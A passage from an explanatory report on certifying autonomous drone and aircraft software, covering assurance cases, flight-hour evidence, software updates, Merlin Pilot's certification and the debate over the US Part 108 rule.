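SORA version 2.5, from 2024, links the levels to target rates for losing control of the operation: about once in 1,000 hours at level III, once in 10,000 at level IV and once in 100,000 at level V. By the formula above, showing these rates through flight hours alone takes 3,000, 30,000 and 300,000 hours. A company could reasonably fly 3,000 hours, and perhaps 30,000 with a large test fleet. At level V, it also needs evidence about the design.

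An operator who uses a parachute to justify a lower assurance level for the mode logic should examine the parachute as critically as that logic. If the parachute's software disarms it whenever the drone is in GROUND mode, a false touchdown detection stops the motors and disables the parachute together. The lower level is justified only if the parachute has its own way of detecting a fall.

### An assurance case for one claim

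*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* defines an *assurance case* as a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use, judged on named concerns such as safety. It connects a claim to its evidence and states what must be true for the evidence to support the claim.

Take the claim that the invented drone does not stop its motors in the air. It needs an exception at once, because some drones cut their motors deliberately to avoid leaving their airspace. The rest of the claim breaks down into parts:

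| Part of the claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The software stops the motors only when it goes from LAND to GROUND | Model checking; a search of the code for every stop command | The autopilot underneath has no failsafe of its own that stops them |
| It makes that change only when the lidar and switch agree | Tests of all 36 transitions; MC/DC and threshold tests of the guard | The drone flies with the settings that the engineers tested |
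| The lidar and switch do not both indicate the ground in flight | Trials in rain and vibration; a calculation of how often both err | No single condition disturbs both |
| Nobody stops the motors by mistake | Trials with pilots and real controllers | Later operators have similar training |
| The motors keep running while the software commands them to | Endurance flights; tests with a motor or battery disconnected | Operators replace worn parts in time |

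The third part is the weakest. The first two concern software that engineers can search and test thoroughly, but nobody can show that two sensors will never be wrong together, so engineers have to state the third claim as a rate. With the earlier figures, both sensors would be wrong on 1 flight in a million if their errors were independent, and a company making 1,000 deliveries a day would lose a drone this way about once every 2.7 years. If rain caused the errors in both, they would be wrong together on 1 flight in 10,000, and the company would lose a drone about every ten days.

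The assurance case helps engineers decide which test to run next. Showing by ordinary flying that both sensors fail together on fewer than 1 flight in a million takes three million flights. If the errors occur only in rain, and it rains on 1 flight in 100, the engineers need to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 rainy flights. That takes 30,000 landings in rain, or a test rig that sprays the sensors, along with evidence that the spray resembles rain. They could also add a minimum time in LAND before the motors can stop. Rain does not affect a clock, so this safeguard is unlikely to fail for the same reason as the sensors.

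An assurance case can also make a bad argument look respectable. The reasons Watchkeeper's project team gave for not treating false touchdowns as a safety issue would fit in the "assumption" column. The case is useful to a regulator only if somebody tries to prove those entries wrong, preferably somebody who is not under pressure to meet the flight schedule.

### What a software update invalidates

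Every piece of evidence applies to a particular version of the aircraft. After a change, engineers have to work out which evidence still applies, and traceability helps because it connects the changed code to its requirements and tests. The result depends on the change:

| Evidence | New lidar filter | New event, "link restored" | New compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-checking proof | Stands, but its lidar assumption needs checking | Run again | Stands |
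| Transition and coverage tests | Run again where they use lidar readings | Run again, with six more cells | Run again |
| Sensor trials in rain | Run again | Stand | Repeat a sample |
| Failure-free flying | Start again for claims about landing | Start again for claims about lost links | Counts if engineers can show that behaviour has not changed |

The first column is the easiest to underestimate because the mode logic has not changed. Its proof still holds and its transition tests still pass, but the claim about the motors may now be false. One example is the update that made the lidar on Amazon's MK30 drones more likely to misread in rain. A list of changed files would include the lidar code, and the assurance case would show that the motors depend on it.

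Automated tests are fairly quick to rerun. A computer can repeat the 36 transition tests in minutes, and SaFUZZ's full set of simulated flights took a little over ten days. Real flights are harder to repeat. Suppose a company has 100 drones that each fly eight hours a day, and updates their software every 30 days. Each version is flown for 24,000 hours, which can show a failure rate of one in 8,000 hours at best. Showing a rate of one in a million hours would take more than ten years without an update. The company must therefore use analysis of the changes to argue that hours flown with earlier versions still count.

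Developers use run-time assurance partly to avoid this work. The evidence for the monitor and backup still applies after they retrain the network, as long as the new version doesn't cause the monitor to switch to the backup more often.

### Merlin and the standard for machine learning

Merlin, an American company, is seeking approval for an autonomous system called Merlin Pilot through the conventional process. The system is meant to fly small aeroplanes from takeoff to touchdown. New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority leads the certification, and the FAA takes part so that it can consider approving the system in the United States.

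According to Ryan (2026), in *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification*, the company announced in August 2026 that two components had completed the third stage of the software review. One is the flight control computer, which directs the aircraft's path. The other interprets spoken instructions from air traffic control and can turn a heading, height or speed into a command for the first. The stages follow the development of the software:

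| Stage | What regulators examine | Merlin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The plans for developing the software | Completed in 2023 |
| 2 | The requirements, design and code | Completed for the flight control computer by October 2025 |
| 3 | Whether tests and other checks show that the software meets its requirements | Completed for both components by August 2026 |
| 4 | The finished evidence | Not yet announced |

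This is progress because the reviewers assessed software intended for certification rather than a demonstration. They judged the software only against its requirements, and the system has not yet received final certification.

Merlin's speech component uses machine learning, which fits DO-178C poorly. Engineers can trace a line of code to a requirement, but not one of a network's millions of learned parameters. Code coverage is also almost worthless here because a simple network runs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so one test may exercise every line regardless of how well the network was trained.

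Merlin and the New Zealand authority dealt with this through an issue paper, a document in which a regulator and a company settle how to handle an unusual feature. Ryan reports that they have agreed on the evidence needed to evaluate the machine-learning functions. The agreement is useful, but it does not show that the functions are safe.

A common standard would spare each company from negotiating its own list of acceptable evidence. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have had a joint group working on machine learning since 2019. Their standard, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, was still a draft in 2025. The planned first edition covered systems that learn from labelled examples on the ground and do not change in flight, so meeting it would not be enough for an autopilot that kept learning in the air.

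### Part 108 and the argument over lighter rules

In the United States, operators have needed individual waivers or exemptions to fly drones beyond their pilots' sight. In August 2025, the aviation regulator and the transport security agency proposed a general rule for such flights, known as Part 108 (FAA and TSA, 2025). Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final version was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, four days before the deadline Congress had set. The requirements below come from the proposal and may change.

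The proposal would rely heavily on automation. The proposal's introduction, quoted by DroneXL (2025), describes an industry that relies on "technology rather than human interaction or intervention" for safety. A flight coordinator could supervise several drones at once without a pilot's certificate. Pilot Institute, a drone school, explains that a simplified interface would limit what the coordinator could do. The aircraft would have to stay stable by itself in normal and abnormal conditions, including equipment failures.

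Pilot Institute's summary includes several requirements that affect mode logic. Software must work "properly and dependably", and no probable failure may create a hazard. A failure in the propulsion or power system must not cause a loss of control. The aircraft must recognise weather and other conditions it was not designed for and avoid them. For the invented drone, that last requirement could mean adding an event for heavy rain and specifying which state follows it from each of the six existing states.

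These are aims, and industry would write the detailed standards for the FAA to accept. According to the FAA's fact sheet, drones would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate. Manufacturers would test their aircraft against the accepted standards and declare that the aircraft comply. The tests would include at least 150 hours of flying to show function and reliability.

By the formula for failure-free flying, 150 hours can show only that failures occur less than about once in 50 hours. If a company with a delivery permit had 100 active drones, each flying eight hours a day, it could have about 16 failures a day at that rate. The actual number should be far lower, because the proposal also asks for development tests, spare power and propulsion, and continuing collection of flight data. But the 150 hours would provide little evidence about rare events.

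The case for lighter rules starts with the burden of the present system. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, argues that the patchwork of waivers has made it hard to expand operations. Pilot Institute gives the example of a pipeline operator that needs 20 separate waivers for its inspections. A small drone also has nobody on board, and it may replace a helicopter crew flying low along the same pipeline. Holding the drone to an airliner's standard could prevent operators from using a safer method.

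Many critics accept this aim. In *Part 108*, VAI, the helicopter industry's association, supports routine flights beyond visual range but finds the draft's approach to them unsatisfactory. The sharpest dispute is over right of way. Drones must now give way to crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, a helicopter or aeroplane that does not broadcast its position electronically would have to give way to drones in some low-level airspace, away from airports and the densest crowds. Its pilot may not see a small drone in time to do so. Ryan notes that the FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January 2026, and that the US Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's planning for preventing collisions between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

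Restricting the coordinator's controls would prevent some of the mistakes that pilots made in the HIFuzz trials, such as leaving the throttle in the wrong position, but it could also prevent people from intervening when the software fails. When the drone in the SaFUZZ trials began switching back and forth between two modes, a test pilot took manual control and prevented a crash. A coordinator watching several drones from miles away might have no way to do this, so the manufacturer would have to find the fault before the flight.

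The two sides could agree on lighter rules for a 5-kilogram drone over farmland and still disagree about Part 108, which would cover aircraft of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms). The proposal partly separates these cases. Heavy agricultural drones flying under a permit must stay away from groups of people, while flights over denser areas need an operating certificate and closer FAA oversight. For the invented drone's motors, much would depend on whether the accepted standards require trials in rain, forced link failures and rechecking the sensors after each update. A manufacturer could fly 150 hours in good weather without doing any of these.
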